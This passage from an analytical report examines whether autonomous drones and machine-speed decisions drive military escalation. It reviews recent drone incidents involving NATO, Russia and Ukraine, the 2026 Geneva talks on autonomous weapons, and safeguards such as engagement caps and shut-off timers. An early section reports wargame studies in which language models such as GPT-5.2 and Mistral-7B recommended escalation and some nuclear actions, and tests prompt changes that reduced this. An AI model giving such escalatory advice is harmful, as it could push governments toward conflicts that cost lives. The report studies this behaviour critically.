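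The deadline may not have caused all of the change in GPT-5.2. Payne included deadlines only in certain scenarios, such as those about the survival of a government or the fear of a first strike, and these might have encouraged escalation anyway. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, which would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline. GPT-5.2's record without a deadline also rests on only four games against other models, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

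The deadline put pressure on the decision-maker without making the fighting faster. GPT-5.2 went through the same steps on every turn whether or not the game had a deadline, but with a deadline it would soon run out of chances to avoid defeat. A government could face the same pressure in a slow war fought entirely by people, for example if it expected to lose its capital by the end of the month.

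GPT-5.2's behaviour is a reason to take deadline pressure seriously if governments use language models as advisers, but it is not evidence that drones reacting to each other in seconds would create such a deadline.

### Ways to make the models less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They used Mistral-7B, a small model, to repeat the part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment that began without a crisis. They chose this model because its developers had done less to prevent harmful answers, which should have made escalation harder to control.

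Elbaum and Panter first lowered the model's temperature, which makes its answers less random because it nearly always picks the most likely next word. In other runs, they left the temperature at 1 and added a short passage to the instructions. In one version, the passage summarised research on escalation. In another, they asked the model to write down how it would balance its goals against the risk of provoking others, and in a third, they asked it to consider ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times and scored the actions of every country.

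| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8 percent |
| Written reflection on goals and risks | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Written reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 percent |

Nuclear actions disappeared when the model reflected on de-escalation. They were already rare without the reflection, at 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across all eight countries and ten runs. The summary of research had much less effect, which suggests that making the model apply an idea to its own situation works better than just giving it the information. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version that Elbaum and Panter tracked day by day.

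They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that some of the escalation in earlier studies depended on settings and instructions that a user can easily change. But a user can also change them back, and a government that wanted aggressive advice could write instructions to get it. Lowering the temperature also makes a model more consistent even when its most likely answer is bad.

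The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model could lower its score by giving in to every demand, but few governments would want an adviser that did this. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used less force than its rivals and lost to them every time. Elbaum and Panter started with a calm situation, so they did not test whether their instructions would still work when a model was losing and running out of time.

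## Drone incidents between states: has speed caused escalation so far?

In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, none of the teams that lost only a drone recommended a military strike. Donald Trump faced almost the same choice in June 2019, after Iran shot down a US drone. He ordered a strike on Iran and then, by his own account, called it off ten minutes before it was due to happen.

### The Global Hawk, 2019

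An Iranian missile destroyed a US Navy Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, over the Strait of Hormuz at about 11:35 pm GMT (early evening in Washington) on 19 June (U.S. Navy, *U.S. Central Command Statement*, 2019). An American general put the drone about 34 km from the Iranian coast, according to Overt Defense's *Iran Shoots Down US Navy RQ-4N Global Hawk* (2019), while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Trump ordered a limited strike the next day and cancelled it that evening (News On 6, 2019), so he had about 24 hours to decide.

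Trump said he stopped the attack after a general told him it would kill about 150 people. He called this "not proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned drone, according to RFE/RL. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) quotes an official who said that planes were in the air, but the Wikipedia article *2019 Iranian shoot-down of American drone* cites an interview in which Trump said that none had taken off.

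The United States had set the ten-minute deadline itself. Iran's radars and missile batteries would still have been there a week later, so the United States lost little by waiting. Trump could also consider whether Iran had meant to provoke him. He told reporters that an Iranian commander probably "made a mistake", although Task & Purpose noted that Iran or its allies had fired at American drones twice earlier that month. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who fired the missile, called the shootdown a clear message.

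The Global Hawk flew largely on autopilot, but people made every decision to use force. Trump's reasoning fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, since he weighed the loss of an uncrewed aircraft against human lives. Even so, he came close to a wider conflict despite having a full day to think. Several of his senior advisers objected when he called off the strike, so another president might have gone ahead with it.

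### The Reaper over the Black Sea, 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, for about half an hour in international airspace. The US military said the jets dumped fuel on it and one hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control during a sharp manoeuvre.

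The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by phone the next day. The United States released video from the drone, protested and continued its surveillance flights, but did not retaliate with force. The Reaper's crew were on the ground, so they had no need to defend themselves.

A drone programmed to defend itself would have had to determine whether the jets were attacking. A fighter that passes within metres and dumps fuel behaves much like an attacker. If the drone had fired back, it might have killed a Russian pilot, and Russia would then have been responding to a death, while the United States would have lost only a drone.

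### Russia's bomber bases, 2025

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. It had spent about 18 months preparing the operation. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, of which roughly half were beyond repair.

The SBU said that people piloted the drones remotely. It said that if a drone lost its signal, software took over, flew it along a planned route and attacked a target chosen in advance. That would make the drones semi-autonomous. Public evidence does not show how many finished their attacks under software control. The bombers were parked, so the software was useful for coping with an unreliable connection, not for reacting quickly.

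The attack came close to the nuclear danger that Horowitz and colleagues describe, because some of the bombers can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to an attack on military facilities that would disrupt the country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yet Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul as planned the day after the attack. On 4 June, Vladimir Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond. Two nights later, Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called the strikes retaliation.

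It is hard to say how much of that attack was retaliation, since Russia had already launched more than 400 drones in a single night before the bases were hit. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, probably in part because it still had its missile submarines and land-based missiles. The loss of some bombers therefore did not force it to choose between retaliating at once and losing the ability to retaliate.

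### Drones over Poland, September 2025

Nineteen Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, according to *Руски дронове над НАТО* (2026) from the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. Allied jets shot down four, the first time they had done so over Poland, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026).

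The incursions continued for about seven hours, which gave commanders time to adjust. Belarus, although an ally of Russia, warned Poland that drones were heading its way. Many of the drones were cheap decoys, and none tried to fight the jets. Shooting at them was also risky, and Polish media later reported that a missile from a jet had damaged a house.

Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which a member can use when it feels threatened, and the alliance sent more forces to its eastern flank. Poland and Russia disagreed about whether the drones had strayed, but neither attacked the other.

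### More incursions in 2026

Frédéric Lemieux, a researcher at Georgetown University, has counted the violations of NATO airspace attributed to Russia. Vesti.bg gives his figures as four in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 in 2026 up to 20 November. The counts include missiles and crewed aircraft, and some drones whose origin nobody has officially confirmed.

Incursions into Romania may have increased because Russia chose to attack Ukrainian targets near the border more often. Romania's defence ministry recorded nine unauthorised entries in 2025 and 39 in 2026. Over the same periods, Russian attacks near the border rose from 28 to 123. That is about 0.32 entries per attack in both years, as one would expect if a fairly constant share of drones strayed. Some entries could still have been deliberate.

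A Romanian analyst quoted by the Kyiv Independent said governments had held fire because a shot might do more damage than the drone, and because Russia might treat a country that fired as a party to the war. Romania's position hardened after a drone hit an apartment block in Galați on 29 May and injured two people. On 24 July, a Romanian F-16 shot down a Shahed-type drone. NATO said its forces received permission to engage only after the drone entered Romanian airspace (Digi24, *Mesajul NATO despre drona doborâtă în România*, 2026).

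Russia did not respond militarily to these losses. It denies responsibility for the incursions, according to ABC News' *Russian drone flies into Poland during overnight strikes on Ukraine, Warsaw says* (2026), and a government cannot easily retaliate for the loss of a drone that it says was not its own. This deniability may have helped prevent escalation. Kempkey and colleagues expect autonomous systems and shorter decision times to weaken deniability in proxy wars.

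On 12 August, NATO ambassadors met in Brussels to discuss the incidents. They held Russia fully responsible for violating Polish and Romanian airspace (Dumitrescu, 2026, *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*).

### How long the pilots had

The fastest well-documented shoot-downs took place on 17 October, when two jet-powered drones entered Romanian airspace over the Black Sea. The first crossed at 5:59 pm and an F-16 destroyed it two minutes later, according to Fakti.bg's *Romania requests NATO meeting after downed drones* (2026). The second lasted four minutes before it was shot down.

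The defenders had more room for human judgement than those times suggest. The F-16s had taken off at 5:43 pm, after radar detected a group of approaching targets, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg. That gave the defenders at least 16 minutes to prepare before the first drone crossed the border. They could settle most questions in advance and then wait only for the crossing. Romania then asked for a NATO meeting three days later and did not invoke Article 4.

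Identifying whose drone it is could take much longer than shooting it down. Many of the drones that enter Baltic airspace are Ukrainian ones that miss their targets in Russia, often because of Russian jamming. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) reports that the Estonian defence minister put the total at 39 and considered the incursions unintentional. Ukraine apologised after a Romanian jet destroyed one over Estonia on 19 May, according to TheBlaze's *Ukrainian military drone shot down over NATO country, prompting apologies* (2026). Automatic retaliation against Russia would have targeted a country that had not launched the drone.

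Three objects that fell in Poland on 20 November caused similar confusion. RMF24's *Będzie strefa zakazu lotów na wschodzie kraju?* reports that the defence minister first described them as two missiles and a jet-powered drone, and that prosecutors took two days to establish that all three were Kh-101 cruise missiles. A Swedish fighter pilot had permission to shoot at one but could not see it in bad weather and held fire, according to The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026), which relays a Kyiv Post report. NATO responded by sending an early-warning aircraft to Poland.

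Three nights later, a Russian drone briefly entered Poland. Commanders again gave permission to shoot, but called off the attack when the drone turned east, because falling wreckage could have hurt people. The Polish military had time to reverse its decision even though many of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine that night were fast. ABC News reports that 64 of the 96 were jet-powered.

Armies are also starting to use interceptor drones in peacetime. On 27 November, Latvia launched one alongside fighter jets after a drone crossed its border, according to *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026). The interceptor returned to its launch site, and the military could not say where the intruder came from or what had happened to it. A clear order to fire does not guarantee success either. Earlier that month, NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania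 and failed, according to *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (Euronews, 2026).

### Poland lowers the bar for firing

Poland has gone furthest in changing its procedures because of speed. In September 2026 it announced that pilots would no longer have to see a target before shooting at it. They can now rely on an object's speed, altitude, flight path and failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Notes From Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026) reports that deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk gave the "very brief" reaction time against jet drones and cruise missiles as one reason for the change.

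A person still makes the decision rather than delegating it, but time pressure has reduced the evidence that person needs. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also relied on a flight path that looked hostile and an unanswered IFF signal. Tomczyk said that decisions to fire would require a high degree of certainty, particularly because civilian aircraft fly in peacetime.

Poland plans to reduce the danger by closing a strip of airspace along its eastern border. According to Defence24's *Will Poland introduce a no-fly zone over its eastern regions?*, Tomczyk said that pilots needed this zone to use the new procedure. An object inside it is less likely to be a civilian aircraft, although it could still be a friendly military aircraft or a stray Ukrainian drone.

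The same official said that NATO had discussed for many months whether to shoot down missiles over Ukraine before they reached member states, and had rejected the idea. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued on 25 November that shooting them down at Ukraine's request could count as self-defence, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Polish jets intercept Russian plane amid heightened tensions with Moscow*. If NATO reversed its decision, its involvement in the war would widen through debate, not because of machine speed.

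### Deaths at sea without a clear attacker

Attacks on merchant ships in the Black Sea tested restraint more severely. Dnews' *Έκτακτη σύγκληση του ΝΑΤΟ για τις επιθέσεις drones κατά εμπορικών πλοίων* reports that drones hit at least five ships near Romania and Bulgaria over about ten days in October 2026, killing at least 23 sailors, and that separate attacks on two chemical tankers left seven people missing. Romania's president said it was too early to confirm that Russia was responsible, and he did not seek consultations under NATO's Article 4 or collective defence under Article 5.

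Lin-Greenberg's teams became much more aggressive when Americans died, but they knew who had fired. Romania didn't know who was responsible, and the dead were sailors on merchant ships, not members of its armed forces. Investigators could spend weeks looking for an attacker because nothing required Romania to respond at once. If Romania had expected another attack within minutes and had felt forced to guess, uncertainty might have made it more likely to escalate.

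### How the war in Ukraine grew

The war between Russia and Ukraine has escalated a great deal, and drones have played a large part. Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukraine in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier, according to Kasapoğlu. He cites estimates that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of personnel casualties on both sides in 2025. Drones accounted for about 40 percent of damaged vehicles in 2024 and between 60 and 70 percent in early 2025.

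The range and targets of Ukraine's drone attacks also expanded. Its naval drones attacked Sevastopol in October 2022 and struck Novorossiysk, about 780 km from Odesa, three weeks later. The following July they hit the bridge between Russia and Crimea. By June 2026, Ukraine was using aerial drones against refineries in Moscow and fuel supplies in Crimea. In November it claimed naval drone attacks on a Russian warship and a cargo vessel in Benghazi, Libya.

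None of this resembles a flash war. Officials chose new kinds of target, engineers built drones that could reach them, and factories produced more of them. A government could see what the enemy had done and decide whether to answer in kind. Russia's launches of jet-powered drones doubled about once a month between June and September 2026, whereas engagements in the earlier model of a flash war could double every ten seconds.

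Production limits how fast this kind of escalation can go. Polish prosecutors found that a Kh-101 missile that crashed on 20 November was made in the fourth quarter of that year, so it was at most seven weeks old. If Russia is firing some missiles within weeks of making them, it cannot quickly increase its attacks without more production or larger reserves.

Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that a software update can, within a week, greatly expand what an existing drone can do, while armies designed their rules and procurement for equipment that changes slowly. An army could therefore give thousands of drones more autonomy much faster than it could build them. People would still have to order the update, but the fighting afterwards might move at machine speed.

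Even if Kasapoğlu is right to call this "hyperwar", the decisions to widen the war were not made at machine speed. Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases lasted hours, but it took 18 months to prepare. After a short strike, the enemy may still spend days choosing its response.

Deliberate escalation can still make a faster crisis more likely. More attacks near Romania led to more drones crossing its border, and Poland loosened its procedures as faster weapons arrived. If countries later respond by letting interceptors attack without human approval, people might no longer be able to slow down a confrontation, even though they chose each step towards it.

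### How much the record can rule out

Lemieux counted 58 incidents between 2022 and November 2026, and none started a war between Russia and NATO. That is somewhat reassuring, but the risk could still be high. If each incident had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all 58 without one would be 56 percent (0.99^58). At the 2026 rate of about 25 incidents a year, the same 1 percent would mean a 22 percent chance of war each year.

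The record makes a much higher risk unlikely. If each incident had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of seeing no war in 58 incidents would be only about 5 percent. These calculations treat the incidents as independent and equally dangerous, which they clearly were not. People also decided whether to fire in these incidents, so the calculations cannot be used to estimate the risk between two forces that return fire automatically.

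Drones have encountered each other far more often in the war in Ukraine, but that war is also a poor test of whether speed causes escalation. People still approve most attacks, and most interceptors chase drones that do not fire back. A small flash war might even go unnoticed. Ukraine credited its interceptors with more than 1,000 kills a day in March 2026, so a sudden chain of 387 engagements, as in the earlier example, would be about a third of a normal day's total. Such a burst also could not turn peace into war, because Russia and Ukraine are already fighting a full-scale war.

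A crisis between states at peace would test the theory better, especially if both had armed drones close together and neither could do without them. India and Pakistan came closer to that situation in May 2025. Both have nuclear weapons, and both used large numbers of drones after India launched missile strikes on 7 May in response to a deadly attack in Kashmir. The fighting spread to air bases before officers arranged a ceasefire over a telephone hotline on 10 May. The fighting lasted four days, and there is no public evidence that automatic return fire drove any of its main steps.

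## Rules and safeguards: what states have agreed and whether it addresses speed

Indian and Pakistani officers could arrange a ceasefire by telephone because the fighting left them time to talk. Limits on autonomous weapons could preserve time to talk in a future crisis if governments agreed on them beforehand. At a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, governments considered whether to negotiate such limits. They agreed to keep working on a text but did not decide whether it will be binding.

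### What the Geneva conference decided

The 128 member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons review it every five years. On 21 November, the seventh review conference gave its expert group two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A News reports that the group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and that a binding protocol remains possible.

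Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority of countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one.

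A majority was not enough because the convention's members decide by consensus, which gives every state an effective veto, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out. In September, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them belong to the convention, about 55 percent of its members.

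Support looked much broader at the United Nations in New York, where 163 states backed a resolution in October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Red Cross described it as a call "to negotiate an instrument". But a government can vote for a resolution without committing itself to a binding treaty or a starting date. In its previous resolution on the subject, for example, the General Assembly asked the convention's members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". That may be why more than twice as many states backed the October resolution as support the campaign for a treaty.

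The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The coalition called the result "watered-down".

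States that want a treaty have another route. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama suggested exploring it at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also told governments they could use a procedural option if consensus failed. But a protocol binds only the countries that join it, so it would do little about a clash between two armies whose governments stayed out.

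### What governments want from the next two years

At the September meeting, the American delegate praised the expert group and asked for more work of the same kind, with specialists explaining in more detail how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily share how they carry out their obligations. The Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

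Turkey said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said states face different threats. China supported developing rules by consensus, but the Lieber Institute criticises China for being so vague that outsiders cannot tell what its commitment to human control means.

Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and complained that a few delegations had changed the text at the last minute. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but would accept one that mixed binding and non-binding parts. France was open to negotiations but equally willing to accept a weaker mandate that everyone could support.

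The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most specific proposals. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare civilians, the wounded or soldiers who surrender. It also proposes restricting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's use is much less likely to change in that time.

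### The "elements for an instrument"

The expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years writing provisions, called "elements", that a future agreement could contain. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the final version covers the definition of the weapons, existing law and prohibitions, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. The elements do not themselves create obligations.

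Before the group adopted its report, the chair put an interpretation of the definition on record, according to a United Nations transcript. Under this interpretation, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its capability rather than the purpose for which engineers designed it. A drone with an autonomous mode could therefore count as an autonomous weapon even if an army bought it mainly for remote control. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have selected and a whole class of targets, as American policy does.

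The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS said that states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage by itself, as well as the area, duration and number of those engagements. States should also make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself. The draft also said that a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

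The adopted version was weaker. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. France said some points still needed work, including limits on a weapon changing its own mission. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice, while the United States called the paragraphs on control a critical advance.

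The elements are mainly about complying with the laws of war, which protect civilians and limit unnecessary suffering. Those laws do not prevent fast escalation. Two swarms could destroy each other over an empty sea without harming a civilian or breaking any of the draft's prohibitions, and still start a crisis between their governments. The proposed limits on area, duration and number could help contain such a fight, although the draft includes them to help commanders anticipate and control the weapons' effects.

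Turkey recorded its understanding that the adopted text allows a weapon to act autonomously within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection might mean turning away from an incoming missile, or it might also mean shooting back. If it includes shooting back, Turkey's reading would permit the automatic return fire that a flash war depends on.

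### Ukraine and the United States

A country under attack has a strong argument against waiting for the Geneva talks. The expert group now has until 2028, while Russia already sends drones without antennas into Ukrainian cities and opposes new restrictions. Interceptors that Ukraine holds back while it waits cannot protect anyone this winter. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

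That argument is a stronger case for using autonomous weapons than for using them without limits. A rule that confines an interceptor to an area does not slow it down. Requiring a person to approve an attack in the last seconds can cause Ukraine to miss an interception, especially under jamming, yet its defence ministry still requires people to verify targets in the final stages. The laws of war also already bind Ukraine, whether or not governments agree on new rules.

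Hoskins calls the human-in-the-loop rule "a nonsensical argument" because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine. His criticism is more persuasive when an operator has a few seconds to confirm a target the software has marked than when the operator approves targets before launch.

American policy gives commanders more freedom. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. At the expert group's March 2026 session, several states pressed for binding language on human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

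The directive contains limits that would work at machine speed. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, its design must prevent it from choosing new targets. Under this rule, a Bumblebee drone could finish attacking the truck its operator marked, but if it lost that truck, it could not pick another.

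### Allowing autonomy only against uncrewed targets

An army could let its weapons attack drones without approval but require a person to approve any attack on a crewed vehicle or aircraft. This would make a fast fight less likely to kill someone, though it would not slow the fighting. The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargame were far more restrained when they had lost only a machine.

In an earlier example, each engagement had a 1 percent chance of killing at least one person, so a chain of 387 engagements had a 98 percent chance of doing so. If this rule cut the risk per engagement to 0.1 percent, the chance of a death in the chain would fall to 32 percent. That is a large improvement, but about one such chain in three would still include a death that a government might feel it had to respond to.

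The Red Cross's proposal would do less to prevent escalation, because it would allow autonomous attacks on crewed tanks and warships. It is meant to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, and attacking a tank puts them at less risk than attacking a bus.

A rule against automatic attacks on crewed aircraft also relies on the software to distinguish them from uncrewed targets. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had classified the jet as a missile, so the rule would not have protected it. The rule works better where crewed aircraft do not fly, such as in the airspace Poland plans to close along its border.

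### Limiting area, duration and number

A limit on area keeps a local fight from spreading to other places. If a drone's software makes it turn back at the edge of a 10 km-wide zone, it cannot carry the fighting to the next province, even if its operator has lost contact. But this relies on accurate positioning, and an enemy that sends the drone false satellite signals might lead it out of the zone. Limiting its fuel or battery charge is therefore a useful second safeguard.

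A limit on how long a drone may operate requires only an onboard clock. It keeps the drone from attacking an hour later, when the situation on the ground has changed, but it does little about a fight that lasts five seconds.

A limit on the number of engagements deals with speed most directly. If two groups of 20 drones meet and each drone may fire only once without approval, there can be at most 40 engagements before a person has to authorise more. Each drone can keep its own count without communicating with the others, so jamming cannot remove the limit.

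The next table compares this cap with a person who can stop every weapon at once. It uses the earlier example in which each engagement sets off an average of 1.5 more.

| Safeguard | Engagements if replies take 10 seconds | Engagements if replies take 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops the weapons after 120 seconds | 387 on average | About 50,500 on average |
| A person stops the weapons after 30 seconds | 8 on average | 32 on average |
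| Each of 40 drones may fire once | At most 40 | At most 40 |

When the machines react twice as fast, a person who needs two minutes to respond faces a far larger fight. With the cap of 40 engagements, faster machines reach the limit sooner but cannot exceed it.

A cap could help even if only one of the two armies used it. If the other army's drones fired only in response, the capped army's 20 shots would draw about 30 replies, and the chain would end at around 50 engagements. If the other army intended to attack anyway, the capped drones would be unable to fire back after their 20 shots until someone authorised them to. An army that expects a large raid would therefore want a high cap, which gives less protection against an accidental chain.

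### Approving a batch of targets beforehand

An operator can approve a group of targets, such as 20 Shaheds on a radar screen, before the interceptors take off. The interceptors then attack at full speed, without pausing for approval before they strike.

This also prevents most automatic replies. A weapon that may attack only the 20 tracks on its list cannot fire at a new drone that shoots at it. But this leaves the weapon unable to defend itself, and an army might add an exception for self-protection that allows automatic replies again.

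Each approval has to apply to a specific target as it moves. A Shahed flying at 185 km/h covers about 15 km in five minutes, so an approval tied to the place where radar first detected it could send an interceptor to a different aircraft. If radar loses a track, or two tracks cross, the safest rule is to cancel the approval and ask the operator again. Approvals could also expire after a few minutes.

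Batch approval becomes delegation if the operator approves every Shahed in the area for the next hour instead of particular tracks. Crews may be tempted to do this during a large raid because it saves a lot of work.

### The power to stop, and automatic shut-off

A person can stop an attack only after noticing a problem, working out what it is, and getting a command to the weapon. If that takes nine seconds, an interceptor flying at 83 metres per second covers about 750 metres in that time. A head-on approach to a jet-powered drone leaves three to five seconds after detection, so the attack would be over before the command arrived.

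The same power is useful earlier in the flight. When an interceptor takes four minutes to reach its target, a supervisor has plenty of time to recall it if someone identifies the target as a friendly aircraft. During a long series of attacks, stopping the whole force can save later targets even if it is too late to save the first. Recalling an interceptor and stopping a force both require a working radio link.

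Automatic shut-off does not depend on someone noticing the problem. A drone might destroy itself after a set time, or break off its attack when it loses contact. Breaking off would undermine the main purpose of terminal guidance in Ukraine, which is to let a drone finish its attack after the link fails. If an FPV drone lost contact 40 seconds from its target, shutting off after 20 seconds would let an enemy stop it with a jammer alone, while shutting off after 60 seconds would be too late to prevent the strike.

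An army could let a drone that lost its link finish the attack its operator had ordered, but require it to land or destroy itself if that target disappeared. This rule would preserve most of the military value of terminal guidance and prevent jamming from turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one.

A shut-off pauses only the army that installs it, unlike a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading for everyone. Two enemies could agree to install matching shut-off timers, but each would have to trust the other not to remove its own.

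### Hotlines and an agreement on incidents

A telephone line between military headquarters cannot interrupt a battle that lasts seconds, but it can help officers establish afterwards that a drone malfunctioned, arrange a pause and prevent the next attack. It can therefore help keep leaders from answering a small clash with a larger one, which is the last step in the argument from speed. The line has to be set up beforehand, and the officer who answers it needs enough authority to give orders to the drone units.

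Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which states would share information about how they deploy weapons that use machine learning. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships operating close together. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met every year to discuss incidents. Horowitz suggests the new agreement could build on existing talks between the United States and China about encounters at sea.

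Regular meetings could reduce misunderstandings before a crisis. One navy might explain to another that its uncrewed boats turn sharply towards an approaching vessel to avoid a collision, so that the other navy's software and commanders do not treat the turn as an attack. After an accident, officers who already knew each other could compare what their sensors recorded. But a government could describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction, or refuse to reveal how its software works for fear that an enemy would exploit it.

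Such an agreement could also require two groups of drones to stay a set distance apart. Drones flying at 310 km/h would take almost ten minutes to close a 50 km gap, or nearly five if both groups flew towards each other. That would give people time to intervene before the first shot. Missiles would cross the gap much faster, so the distance would have to depend on what the drones carried.

Horowitz counts his proposal among "confidence-building measures", steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. These measures include the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which 60 countries have endorsed, and a November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control nuclear weapons. None of them would restrain a government that wants to escalate, and Horowitz does not claim that they address every risk.

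### Whether anyone could check

Arms inspectors have usually checked physical things. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which gave both governments a result their experts could confirm. They argue that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers can study the inner workings of a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

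A rule on human approval is even harder to check, because an army can change a drone's software after an inspection. An antenna shows that a person could approve an attack by radio, but not that anyone did. Most armies would not let inspectors read their software, and Turkey has stated that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

An army might instead offer records of its attacks, with a time and an electronic signature for every approval. Those records could expose careless cheating, such as 50 approvals by one operator in one second. But a program can sign the approvals and add a believable delay to each. Even a genuine signature cannot show whether the operator examined the target or just accepted what the software proposed.

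Physical limits are easier to verify. Radar and satellites can help show whether two groups of uncrewed ships have stayed 50 km apart, and inspectors can count launchers or measure a fuel tank. These checks could show how far the weapons can travel and roughly how many could fire before people have time to act, though they wouldn't prove that a person approved an attack. The two sides could also check distance during a crisis, when inspectors would have no access to the software.
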